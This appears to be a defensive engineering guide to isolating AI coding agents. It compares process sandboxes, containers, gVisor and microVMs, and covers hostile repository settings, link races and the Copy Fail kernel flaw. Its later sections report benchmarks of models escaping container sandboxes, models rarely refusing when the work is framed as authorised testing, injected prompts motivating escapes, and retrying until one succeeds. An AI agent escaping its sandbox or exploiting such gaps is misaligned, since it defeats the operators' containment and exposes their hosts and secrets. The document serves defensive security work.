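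Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta tool that sandboxes all of Claude Code, blocks writes to the project's Git hooks and to several of Claude Code's configuration files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it builds its list of blocked paths once, at launch, so the list misses any repository that the agent clones or creates later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session created.

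A default list will always leave something out. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* adds `.devcontainer`, a folder of settings for the container in which an editor opens the project. No list can cover build scripts and tests, because editing them is often the agent's job. Alderson points out in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* that an agent allowed to run the tests can run anything, since it can also write them. If the engineer runs the test suite on her laptop after the agent has finished, the agent's code runs with her access.

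### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A hostile settings file can also arrive with somebody else's repository, before an agent has done any work. The three Claude Code vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had agreed to anything all came from parsing something in the folder too early. In the simplest, a developer was exposed by starting Claude Code in a repository she had cloned only to review a pull request. Each fix was to wait for the user's answer. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting local connections the same way they would treat a request from the internet.

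The fix determines when the program asks whether to trust a folder, but the user can judge only what the folder contains at that time. If the engineer trusts her project on Monday and a package script changes its settings on Tuesday, her approval doesn't account for the new settings.

Git has a similar safeguard with a similar limit. By default, Git refuses to read the configuration of a repository that belongs to another user or to run its hooks. This check depends only on who owns the repository, regardless of its contents. Files that a sandbox writes through a shared folder may well belong to the engineer, in which case the check passes.

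### Four ways to share the project

The company can avoid most of these problems by choosing how the agent gets the project in the first place.

| Arrangement | What sandboxed code can do to the host's files | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | Read, change and delete anything in the folder | Very little; edits appear on the host at once |
| Read-only mount | Read them | The agent can explain the bug but not fix it, and tests that write to the folder fail |
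| Mount that forbids deletion | Read and change them | The agent can't remove an obsolete file or clear up after itself |
| Separate copy, reviewed before merging | Nothing, if a program outside makes the copy | Somebody has to fetch, read and merge the changes |

Claude Cowork offers the first three. Forbidding deletion makes sense for office work, where the worst likely accident is losing documents, although an agent could still ruin a spreadsheet by overwriting it. Forbidding deletion would not have helped the engineer with the hook, because the install script only had to add a file.

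For code, the main choice is between a direct mount and a separate copy. Docker's *Workflow patterns* recommends the direct mount for focused work on one branch, where the engineer and the agent take turns. The main drawback is that when the engineer switches branches, the agent's files change too. A separate copy lets several agents work on the same repository at once. In Docker's version, the user has to choose this mode when creating the sandbox and can fetch the agent's changes only while the sandbox is running. These restrictions matter little for a job like the company's, which ends in a pull request anyway.

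Docker also describes a compromise: the engineer makes a second working folder for the same repository and mounts only that folder. Edits appear immediately. The repository's Git data stays outside the sandbox, so the agent can't reach the repository's hooks, but it can't use Git either. The build scripts and editor settings in the second folder are as exposed as before, and so is the pointer file that Codex protects.

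An agent working on a separate copy of a project may still be able to read the original files. Docker's clone mode makes its copy by mounting the whole project folder read-only in the sandbox, including files that Git ignores. In the company's case, the agent could read the `.env` file with the production password, which is another reason for a program outside the sandbox to make the clone.

Teams should also look for channels other than the project folder. Docker warns that code in a local sandbox can put text on the host's clipboard, and advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. For some agents, Docker Sandboxes also shares a store of skills (packaged instructions and scripts an agent can load) with the host, even when the user mounts no project.

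### Why links must be resolved before a path is checked

All these arrangements depend on software that can tell whether a file is inside the permitted folder. Symbolic links make this harder. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, so a link inside the project can lead to the engineer's SSH key. A program that checks only the link's own path will approve it because it is in the permitted folder, and the operating system will then follow the link and open the key. The program has to work out where the path leads and check that location instead. Anthropic mentions failing to do this as an easy mistake to make when building a product like Cowork.

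When a requested path is a link, Claude Code's file tools check both that path and the path of the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both paths match, whereas a deny rule applies if either does. Anthropic gives the example of a link in a permitted project folder that leads to a key in `~/.ssh`. The key's location doesn't match the allow rule but does match the deny rule, so Claude Code blocks the read.

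Resolving a link before checking it still leaves a gap, because code in the sandbox might change the link after the check and before the program opens the file. The developers of the Go programming language warn about this kind of race. Since version 1.24, Go has let programs open files relative to a fixed directory in a way that resists links leading outside it. When Claude Code opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place.

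Hard links are worse than symbolic links because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target path to resolve. According to Docker, if a file in a directly mounted folder is a hard link to a file outside it, the agent can read and change that file, and Docker's access policies don't prevent it. This can happen without an attacker, because some package managers save disk space by hard-linking each project's packages to one shared store. An agent that edits a package in one project could then change it in others. A separate copy of the source code, with its own installed packages, doesn't have this problem.

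### What a person must read in the company's pull request

The agent's fix leaves the sandbox as a patch, a text file listing the lines to add and remove. The agent loop passes the patch to the pull-request tool, which applies it to its own clean clone and pushes the result. The tool should never run Git commands in the sandbox's copy of the repository. According to Git's documentation, hooks and configuration in an untrusted `.git` folder take effect as usual, but cloning untrusted content is generally safe because the clone doesn't include them.

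The push may start the build server before anyone has read the change. GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so automated workflows don't run on its changes until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that workflows may have access to tokens and other secrets. It also says that waiting for approval slows the agent down, and announces a setting that lets administrators turn the requirement off. The company uses its own tool to open pull requests, so it can't assume that GitHub's default for Copilot will apply and has to set up its own rule.

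Holding every change for human review would be safest, but the agent needs test results to correct its work. The company can let ordinary source code and tests run automatically if the build server is disposable, holds no secrets and has the same network limits as the sandbox. Without those network limits, hostile code could stay inactive until it reached the build server, then send the source code out from there.

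| Part of the pull request | What would run or obey it | The company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected date calculation and its new test | The build server, then colleagues' laptops | The build server may run them; a colleague reads them before merging or running them on a laptop |
| `package.json` and the list of exact package versions | Package installers on the build server and on laptops | A person reads them before any install |
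| `Makefile` and other build scripts | The build server and laptops | A person reads them before any build |
| New symbolic links | Any program that follows them | A person checks where they lead before anyone checks out the branch |
| Workflow files in `.github/workflows` | The build server | The pull-request tool refuses them |
| Editor and `.devcontainer` settings | A colleague's editor when she opens the project | The pull-request tool refuses them |
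| Agent settings and instruction files | The next agent to work on the project | The pull-request tool refuses them |

The leap-day fix should touch only the first row. If a job needs a new workflow or editor setting, an engineer can make that change by hand. GitHub has a separate permission for changing workflow files, which the tool's token doesn't need. If the tool refuses these files, the reviewer has a shorter list to check, which helps because reviewers get tired of diffs just as they do of permission prompts.

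The reviewer should read the change on GitHub's website before opening the branch in an editor or a coding agent, since either could run code from the branch. The reviewer should not be the engineer who asked for the fix. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request, and the company should apply the same rule to its agent.

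Changes to the sandbox's own allowlist also need review. The University of Cambridge's guidance for its developers on Docker Sandboxes recommends declaring each project's allowlist in the repository. A colleague then sees any new domain during review, whereas exceptions added on one engineer's machine can pile up unnoticed. The company already keeps its sandbox policy out of any repository the agent can edit, so it should put the allowlist in a separate repository and review changes there.

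## Choosing the kind of isolation

The company still needs software to enforce its decisions about what code in the sandbox may read, where it may connect and how a patch gets out. The four common kinds are the process sandbox, the container, the userspace kernel and the microVM. They differ mainly in how much of the host's software the sandboxed code can reach, which matters because a flaw anywhere in that software could let the code out.

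A program relies on the kernel for operations such as opening a file or sending data, and each request it makes to the kernel is called a system call. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a detailed comparison on the personal blog shayon.dev, counts roughly 340 system calls in Linux, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them.

The four kinds of isolation are easiest to compare by following one request through each. Suppose a malicious install script tries to open the engineer's SSH key at `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`.

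### Process sandbox

A process sandbox runs the command as an ordinary program on the host and has the host's kernel apply extra limits to it. The sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex and the Cursor editor work this way.

Sandlock, the process sandbox by Wang and Zheng, sets most of its rules before the script starts. It gives the kernel a list of folders the script may read or write, using Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. When the script tries to read the key, the kernel refuses because the list doesn't cover it. Some decisions, such as whether to allow a particular web request, can't be made in advance. For those, the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor program outside the sandbox decides.

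This boundary holds only if the host's kernel has no exploitable flaw in any code that the permitted system calls reach, and the supervisor makes its decisions correctly.

A process sandbox adds very little overhead. On an ordinary Linux workstation, Wang and Zheng ran a trivial command in about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock added 5. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 writes a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the measurement noise. Small network messages that the supervisor had to approve took 55 microseconds per round trip instead of 20, but the added delay is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

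Python, Node.js, `make` and the test runner `pytest` all ran unmodified in Sandlock once Wang and Zheng had given them access to their temporary folders. The pair haven't yet tested a wider range of tools. Sandlock won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12, where it could enforce only part of its policy.

### Container

A container hides the key from the script instead of denying access to it, as a process sandbox does. The script's request still goes to the host kernel, but the kernel looks up the path in the container's own view of the file system. That view doesn't include the engineer's home directory, so the kernel returns an error saying the file doesn't exist.

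The script still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. Docker's default settings block some 40 to 50 of these calls, according to shayon.dev, which leaves about 300 that run the same kernel code every other program on the machine uses. The boundary therefore depends on the kernel and on the container runtime, the program that sets up the container's view. In January 2024, researchers disclosed that runc, the standard runtime, could leave a connection to the host's files open when it started a container. Code inside could use that connection to reach the host even though the container's view was intact. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025.

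Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Wang and Zheng also found that Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed in Docker. In their separate test of small network messages, Docker was as fast as the bare machine, so the slowdown depends on the workload.

The main advantage of containers is compatibility. The company can build an image with the right versions of Node.js and its database, and every job starts from the same files. On a Mac, Docker runs all its containers inside one shared Linux virtual machine. A script that escapes its container gains access to that virtual machine, including the other containers and any folders the Mac shares with it, but it would need a second escape to control the Mac itself.

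### Userspace kernel

A userspace kernel puts a second, smaller kernel between the script and the host. The best-known one is Google's gVisor. In shayon.dev's account, the request for the key goes like this:

1. The script makes the usual system call to open a file.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and gives it to the Sentry, an ordinary program that reimplements about 200 Linux system calls.
3. If the Sentry needs a file from the host, it asks the Gofer, a separate program that handles file access.
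4. The Gofer can reach only the files that the sandbox's configuration shares with it. The key isn't among them, so the script gets an error.

The Sentry uses only about 70 of the host's system calls. An attacker would normally need to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then a second flaw reachable through those calls. The Sentry has had security flaws, but it is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C.

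The Sentry reduces speed and compatibility. Every system call takes a longer path, which most affects programs that read and write many small files, such as npm installs and databases. The Sentry also lacks some Linux features, and Wang and Zheng warn of trouble with build tools that depend on the fine details of system calls. A team can find out whether its own build is affected only by running it in the sandbox.

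### MicroVM

In a microVM, the script's request goes to the microVM's own kernel, called the guest kernel, and not to the host's kernel. The guest kernel looks for the file on a virtual disk that has never held the engineer's key, so it returns a "file not found" error.

The guest kernel relies on the host for data from outside the virtual machine. To read its disk, it sends a request to a virtual device, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor supplies the data. If the engineer has shared her project folder, a file-sharing service passes requests for that folder to the host, which opens the real files. The boundary therefore depends on the processor's virtualization features, the part of the host's operating system that manages them, the monitor and any file-sharing service. If the script exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it gains control only of its own virtual machine.

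That is much less code than a whole Linux kernel, but it still has to be correct. Prasakis says the security of his SideKernel sandbox follows from its architecture, but acknowledges that nobody has formally reviewed the implementation. Firecracker, the microVM monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, keeps its code small by leaving out features. For example, it can't give a virtual machine direct use of a graphics card, whereas the larger Cloud Hypervisor can.

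A microVM uses more memory than the other kinds of isolation because it runs a whole kernel. Almost any Linux program works inside it, including a container manager, but the host machine must support hardware virtualization, which some rented servers don't offer. An agent working in a Linux microVM on a Mac can't test native Mac applications there.

Shared folders cause smaller problems. Prasakis tested five microVM sandboxes on macOS, and none of them notified programs inside when a file changed on the host, so a test runner that waits for the engineer to save a file would keep waiting. In two of the five, file permissions didn't carry across either. The company avoids both problems by giving the agent its own copy of the project.

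WebAssembly is another option for programs compiled to it, and it lets code call only the functions its host supplies. The company's job runs ordinary copies of Git, npm and a database server, so it would need a WebAssembly version of each.

### How much start-up time matters

A comparison table in Wang and Zheng's paper gives approximate start-up times of 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for two older process sandboxes, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng, who built one of the products, measured Sandlock and Docker in its usual mode, but they don't explain where the other figures come from. The figures are good enough to show the scale of the differences, but not reliable enough for choosing between gVisor and Firecracker.

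The time each sandbox adds matters if every command gets a new one. Suppose the leap-day fix takes 50 commands. At 6 milliseconds each, the sandboxes add 0.3 seconds to the job, and at 300 milliseconds they add 15 seconds. Wang and Zheng have in mind a new sandbox for every command when they argue that containers are too slow for agents.

In the company's job, by contrast, the installed packages and the test database have to persist between commands, so the code's sandbox starts once and stays up until the job ends. Even the slowest option then adds less than a second to a job that lasts minutes. A company that starts thousands of short jobs could prepare a microVM with its packages installed, save a snapshot of it and restore copies within milliseconds. Like any image, the snapshot should hold no passwords or job data.

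Start-up time is therefore a poor reason for this company to pick a weaker boundary. Runtime overhead matters more, especially for gVisor, because it slows the whole test suite.

### Configuration and strength

A boundary's strength is how hard it is to get past it to do something it is configured to block. A configuration mistake can completely undo that strength, because code can then do what should have been blocked without exploiting a flaw in the boundary.

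Docker's privileged mode removes the filter on system calls, the limits on administrator powers and the barrier around the host's devices. The result still looks like a container, with its own files and process list, but code inside has most of what it needs to take over the host. Developers often turn this mode on to improve security. shayon.dev describes people who want a second sandbox inside the container, find that setting it up requires one extra power, and grant them all, which removes several layers of protection to add one. It is better to grant only that power, or to choose a kind of isolation that doesn't need it.

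A container with access to the container manager's socket is just as exposed, however strict its other settings are. Teams whose tests must start containers can use Docker Sandboxes, where each microVM has a private container manager with no connection to the host's.

MicroVMs also have settings to check, because some convenience features give code inside a way to affect something outside. Docker Sandboxes forwards the engineer's SSH agent into the microVM whenever the usual environment variable is set on her laptop. Its default allowlist includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models. SideKernel automatically makes any port that opens inside the sandbox available on the host, and Prasakis accepts the risk that a hostile agent could use this to offer the engineer a malicious service.

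Caps on memory, processor time and the number of processes stop an agent from freezing the machine, but they don't replace isolation because they don't restrict which files it can read. Sandlock enforces its caps through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng say this is enough for buggy code, but that the kernel's own controls are stronger against deliberate abuse.

A process sandbox that blocks access to the SSH key protects it better than a microVM with the key mounted inside, so the company should get the configuration right first. The strength of the isolation starts to matter once the script would have to break out of the sandbox to take anything useful.

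### Copy Fail: one flaw beneath every container

On 29 April 2026 the security firm Theori disclosed CVE-2026-31431, a Linux kernel flaw known as Copy Fail that lets a program with no special rights take full control of the system. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee, who had help from Theori's AI-based tool for finding flaws in source code. A public 732-byte demonstration program worked on many Linux distributions released since 2017. According to Red Hat, it works every time on an unpatched kernel.

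The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) gave this flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Security teams call such a flaw local because an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to exploit it. That requirement is a real obstacle on a server that runs only its owner's programs. But an agent's sandbox is meant to run code from strangers, so anyone whose package the agent installs already meets the requirement.

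Containers gave little protection against the flaw. Code in a container with default settings and no extra privileges could change what the host and other containers read from a shared file (Docker, 2026). Every container on a server uses the same kernel, so one kernel flaw put all of them at risk.

Prompt updating didn't fully solve the problem, because the demonstration program came out before many distributions had a patch. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026) records that by 1 May the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use, with a deadline of 15 May for action. In its post of 27 May, Docker still described Ubuntu as waiting for its kernel fix.

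Docker meanwhile tried to block the part of the kernel that the program relied on, which Docker's default settings had left open. The first attempt broke networking for many 32-bit programs. The second, in version 29.4.3, fixed this but fully protects only hosts with an additional Linux security system switched on. Docker says the real fix is a patched kernel.

This weakens the assumption that breaking well-maintained isolation takes a specialist. Once Theori's program was public, an amateur could copy it, and for days or weeks even a diligent company on some distributions had no patch to install. On 7 May the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another such flaw, Dirty Frag, which also gives an ordinary user full control of affected Linux systems, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). A team that relies on a shared kernel needs to know in advance what it will do when a flaw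 is public but has no patch, even if that only means stopping its agents until the patch arrives.

An unpatched guest kernel in a microVM has the same flaw. But CERT/CC says that code can't use the flaw directly to get from the guest to the host, so the damage stays within one virtual machine. That damage is small if the microVM is disposable and holds a copy of one repository.

### Red Hat's experiment

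In July 2026 Red Hat tested what each layer stops. It ran the same coding agent, from the same image and with the same model, in three set-ups on its OpenShift platform:

- The first used only a microVM, through a Red Hat product called OpenShift sandboxed containers. Nothing filtered its network traffic.
- The second used only a policy sandbox, NVIDIA's OpenShell, inside an ordinary container. OpenShell limits files and system calls through the kernel and sends outgoing connections through a proxy with an allowlist.
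- The third ran OpenShell inside the microVM.

In the first test, Red Hat tried to send the agent's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, to a program on the same cluster that recorded whatever arrived. Red Hat based the scenario on a prompt injection hidden in a code change, but it ran the command directly, without a model.

The second test used a harmless version of the Copy Fail program that tried to alter a marker file in the image. Red Hat then started a new container from the same image on the same server and read the marker there. If the alteration appeared in the new container, the program had reached beyond its own sandbox.

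| Test | MicroVM only | Policy sandbox only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send out environment variables | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use the published kernel flaw | Blocked | Reached another container | Blocked |

Leaving the model out makes sense for a test of the sandbox, since it assumes the worst about the model's judgment. But the result then doesn't show how often an agent would obey the injected prompt.

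The microVM leaked because it was configured without an egress rule, which let a plain request to another machine through. A microVM with a firewall or Docker's proxy should have stopped the request too, so the result isn't an argument for OpenShell in particular.

The second row is more informative about strength. OpenShell had all its protections on, but they didn't help because each relies on the kernel that the program attacked. Red Hat argues that blocking the affected part of the kernel would have broken encryption libraries. Docker did block it, and CERT/CC recommends doing so but warns that some applications may stop working. A policy sandbox could therefore have stopped this program, but only if the sandbox's makers had known beforehand which part of the kernel to block.

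The microVM's success in the test does not show that the host stays safe when the guest kernel is compromised. The program failed to alter the marker even inside the virtual machine, because of the way the microVM got its files from the host. The case that a microVM would protect the host rests on the design of microVMs and on CERT/CC's analysis, which are good reasons but a different kind of evidence from a test result.

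Red Hat sells the microVM product and uses the results to argue for running both layers together. It doesn't report how many times it ran each test, but it has published the files needed to repeat the tests, and the results match what each design should do.

In the combined set-up, OpenShell runs inside the microVM with the agent, which is a limitation the table doesn't show. Red Hat points out that an attack on a shared kernel could corrupt OpenShell's proxy as well as bypass it. Code that took over the guest kernel might therefore switch off the allowlist and send out the company's source code without escaping the virtual machine. This is another reason for the company to enforce its network limits outside the microVM.

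### Candidates for the company's job

The table compares the four kinds of isolation. The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, and those for gVisor and Firecracker are approximate.

| Kind | What answers the script's request for the key | What must be free of exploitable flaws | Start-up | Running cost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, which refuses | The host's kernel and any supervisor | About 6–30 ms | Almost none | Host tools work once they have their folders |
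| Container | The host's kernel, which finds no such file | The host's kernel and the container runtime | About 250–300 ms | From none to about a quarter of database speed | Very good for Linux programs |
| Userspace kernel | gVisor's own kernel and file service | gVisor first, then the part of the host's kernel it uses | About 200 ms | Highest for work with many files | Good, but some system calls are missing |
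| MicroVM | The guest kernel, which finds no such file | The virtualization software, the processor and any file-sharing service | About 100 ms | More memory for each sandbox | Very good for Linux programs, if the machine supports virtualization |

Of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists, 12 rely solely on virtual machines and most of the others use containers or process sandboxes. None is described as using a userspace kernel, so a company that wants one, such as gVisor, will probably have to set it up itself.

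For the leap-day job, the realistic candidates are these:

| Candidate | Kind | What suits the job | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox built into its coding agent | Process sandbox | It needs no image and adds almost no delay | Refuse access to the engineer's keys, and keep the laptop's kernel patched |
| Sandlock | Process sandbox | It can allow package downloads and refuse uploads | Use a recent Linux kernel, and install a certificate so that it can inspect encrypted requests |
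| An ordinary Docker container | Container | One image holds the right tools and the database | Avoid privileged mode and the manager's socket, add a firewall, and patch the host's kernel |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | It keeps most of the host's kernel out of reach | Try the whole test suite first, for both speed and missing system calls |
| Docker Sandboxes on the laptop | MicroVM | It comes with a network proxy and a private container manager | Create it without a shared folder, leave out the SSH agent, and cut down the default allowlist |
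| OpenShift sandboxed containers on a server | MicroVM | It runs the company's existing container images | Add network limits outside the microVM |

The company can compare the kinds of isolation by running the billing product's full test suite in each, with the database inside. That takes an afternoon or so and will reveal a missing system call or a slow disk much sooner than published figures would. The company should test with the settings it means to keep, and shouldn't count a candidate as passing if it passes only in privileged mode.

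## Deciding how much isolation is enough

The company can use the billing product's test suite to find out which candidates run its code properly, but not which of them is strong enough. It can't calculate a work factor for any of them, but it can make good progress on that question by working out how much of the harm it fears requires breaking the boundary at all.

### Why a breakable boundary can be worth having

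A process sandbox or a container shares the host's kernel, so somebody with a working kernel exploit can get out. It doesn't follow that such a sandbox is useless. The argument for using one goes like this:

1. Most harm from a coding agent needs no escape, because the agent can do it with access it already has.
2. Moving secrets and systems out of the sandbox, and limiting where the code can connect, prevents most of that harm.
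3. Nearly everything left requires an escape. A boundary that only specialists can break stops accidents, amateurs and ordinary malicious packages, which together account for nearly all harmful sessions.
4. The boundary is therefore worth having, even though a specialist could break it.

The claim that most harm doesn't require escaping the sandbox is the best supported, since NVIDIA's testers, the agent at PocketOS and Grigorev's agent all used ordinary permissions. But every case had an easy route open, so these cases don't show how many attackers would have attacked the isolation if there had been no easier route.

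The claim about who causes harmful sessions is weaker. It is plausible for a company that fixes invoices, but a company whose source code would interest a foreign government can't assume it.

In April 2026, Wang and Zheng made the strongest argument for sandboxes that share the host's kernel with Sandlock. It reduces what the code can reach, makes escape harder, and adds so little delay that people have little reason to switch it off, so it protects them better than a stronger sandbox they would avoid using. Wang and Zheng have an interest in this argument, since a sandbox that shares the host's kernel is only worth building if the argument is right. They also leave kernel flaws out of their threat model, but that doesn't show such flaws are rare.

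### NVIDIA's order of priorities

In January 2026 NVIDIA's AI Red Team divided its controls for coding agents into mandatory and recommended ones:

| Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Keep secrets away from the agent and supply them only as needed |
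| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Block reads outside the project folder |
| | Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts |
| | Ask the user afresh each time an action would break the rules |
| | Replace sandboxes regularly, so that code and secrets don't pile up |

NVIDIA chose the mandatory controls because they block the simple attacks its team had seen in practice. It acknowledges that an attacker could still exploit kernel flaws to take full control of the host. A team that applies only the mandatory controls accepts that risk and should record the decision in its threat model.

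The ranking supports the argument for imperfect isolation, but calling virtualization "recommended" doesn't mean it is an unnecessary extra. NVIDIA notes that virtualization's overhead is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. It prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel, but warns that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualization.

Putting secrets in the recommended column looks like a mistake. An allowlist rarely blocks every way out, as the Cowork leak showed, and an attacker could use any remaining gap to steal a readable key. By July, NVIDIA was telling teams never to let an agent reach a long-lived secret. In the same post, it ranked its controls roughly by importance, with access to the agent first and a hardened sandbox second. It listed Docker, its own OpenShell and a virtual machine as possible sandboxes, and did not require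 a separate kernel.

### Estimating the loss

A simple formula shows when stronger isolation is worth more than an emptier sandbox:

yearly loss = n × q × (V_in + e × V_out)

Here n is the number of agent sessions in a year, and q is the share of them that turn harmful for any reason. V_in is the loss a harmful session can cause from inside the sandbox, e is the chance that such a session leads to an escape, and V_out is the further loss if it does.

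Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a year and one in a thousand turns harmful, for a total of ten harmful sessions a year. The figures in this table are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters.

| Situation | V_in | e | V_out | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000 | 0.01 | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Stronger isolation | $50,000 | 0.001 | $500,000 | $505,000 |
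| Valuables moved out | $500 | 0.01 | $500,000 | $55,000 |
| Both changes | $500 | 0.001 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Valuables moved out, but half of harmful sessions escape | $500 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $2,505,000 |

Making escape ten times harder reduces the original loss by about 8%, while moving anything valuable out of the sandbox reduces it by 90%. A company that can do only one of these this month should do the second.

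However, stronger isolation saves $45,000 a year whether or not the company has emptied the sandbox, because V_in doesn't affect that saving. If a microVM costs less than $45,000 a year to run and maintain, this company should buy it in either case. The sufficiency argument supports emptying the sandbox first, but it doesn't justify ignoring isolation afterwards.

Isolation also becomes the main remaining problem once the sandbox is nearly empty. Escapes contribute more to the loss than the sandbox's contents do when e exceeds V_in / V_out. That threshold falls from 10% at the starting point to 0.1% after the company moves the valuables out. Escapes then account for $5,000 of the $5,500 average loss per harmful session.

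The last row shows where the argument fails. The sandbox holds almost nothing, but half of the harmful sessions escape onto a machine where they can do $500,000 of damage. The company could fix this by running the sandbox on a disposable server. If an escape there cost only $5,000, the yearly loss would be $30,000, even at the same escape rate.

The table oversimplifies because its inputs affect one another. Taking away an easily stolen key may lead more attackers to try to escape. On these figures, moving the valuables out would still be worthwhile unless it raised e from 1% to about 11%. A sandbox also accumulates downloaded code, cached logins and files from old projects. NVIDIA suggests creating a sandbox for each task, or rebuilding a longer-lived virtual machine on a schedule, such as weekly.

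A single value of e also averages accidents together with deliberate attacks. Suppose nine of the ten harmful sessions are accidents that never lead to an escape, and the tenth involves an attacker who escapes 10% of the time. The average is still 1%, but a stronger boundary saves money only if it is stronger against that attacker, not just against less skilled ones.

Finally, a yearly average can make a rare disaster look affordable. With ten harmful sessions a year, the chance of at least one escape is nearly 10% if e is 0.01 and about 1% if e is 0.001. A small company that could not survive losing $500,000 should care more about that difference than about the $45,000 difference in average yearly loss.

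The company can count its sessions and price its resources from the list it has already made. It can only guess q and e, so it should try several values of each and see whether its decision changes.

### Published exploits

The argument holds only if breaking the boundary takes a specialist. That can suddenly stop being true, as it did for unpatched shared kernels when Theori released its program for exploiting CVE-2026-31431.

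Publishing a flaw raises e in the formula until the host is patched. Suppose the company has moved its valuables out but runs its agents in containers, and a published flaw raises e from 0.01 to 0.5 for two weeks. With the invented figures, those two weeks would cost about $96,000 on average, nearly twice as much as the other fifty weeks combined. The company could avoid most of that cost by stopping its agents during that time.

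A shared kernel provides enough isolation only if someone watches for new kernel flaws and has the authority to stop the agents. A company that can't tolerate stopping them should use a separate kernel.

### When the model is the specialist

Splitting threats by skill works when attackers supply their own skill. It works less well if an amateur can get it from the model.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests models on SandboxEscapeBench, 18 tasks in which a model tries to break out of a container with a known weakness. Within months of the first results, a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved every task at least once.

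The speed at which models improve is a reason not to rely on last year's estimate of what they can do. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model solved the hardest tasks, which were estimated to take an experienced professional an hour or two.

The benchmark mostly shows that a capable model will find a mistake such as privileged mode or access to the container manager's socket if the company makes one, and can often use a published flaw if the company hasn't installed the patch. The easiest tasks used mistakes of the first kind, which the company has already ruled out. The results don't show that models can break a well-maintained sandbox. The researchers planted every weakness, told the model to escape, and had nobody watching for attacks. All the flaws were already public, and the study didn't cover escapes from virtual machines.

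OpenAI's agents went further when they used previously unknown flaws as steps toward attacking Hugging Face, but the company's agent has little reason to attack anything.

An injected prompt could give the model a reason to try to escape the sandbox. The attacker would need to write persuasive text, and the model would supply the technical skill. The company can't count on the model to refuse. When the benchmark's prompt described the work as authorised testing for an ethical security company, the Claude models almost never refused, and GPT-5.2 initially refused only 4 of the 18 tasks. An attacker can falsely make the same claim in an issue comment.

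This weakens the line between non-experts and specialists more than published exploits do, because updates don't remove it. The company should estimate e based on the most skilled person or model in the session, which may be the company's own model. Most injected prompts will still ask for something simpler, such as a secret, and most will fail. Skilled attempts should therefore be rare in ordinary coding work, but nobody has measured how rare.

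### Repeated attempts

Even a small chance of escape becomes large if an attacker can keep trying. If each try independently succeeds with probability e, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)^k. For e = 0.01 and k = 100, that is 63%.

Marchand and colleagues report that many of their original runs cost about $1 each, so 100 attempts to escape would cost around $100. Success also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text a model could process, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. Limiting how long an agent may work therefore limits its chance of escape, though the limit has to leave enough time for the job.

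The figure of 63% is probably too high for a single server, because the tries are not independent. Suppose 1% means that one server in a hundred has a flaw the attacker can use. Attacking the same server 100 times doesn't change whether it has the flaw, so the chance of success stays near 1%. If the 1% instead reflects luck on each try, such as whether the model thinks of the right approach, repetition helps and 63% is about right. Real cases will fall somewhere between.

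Attackers can also repeat a planted prompt until the model obeys, which raises q. Anthropic reported a 5–6% success rate after 100 attempts. Independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would give 9.5%, so the attempts may not have been fully independent, although the 0.1% figure is too rounded to be sure.

Failed escapes are often easy to notice, which helps the defender. In the longer benchmark runs, the sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 47% to 65% of the failures of three other models, because the models had broken it, usually early in the attempt. If the company's system restarted the sandbox after each crash without alerting anyone, the attacker could keep trying. If it stopped the job after five failed tries, the 63% chance of an escape would fall to about 5%.

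### Should a virtual machine be the minimum?

Under some official advice, a shared kernel is never enough. According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises using a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, as a "bare minimum". The NCSC also advises running a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges that the program doesn't need. Marchand and colleagues agree, and recommend that agent developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

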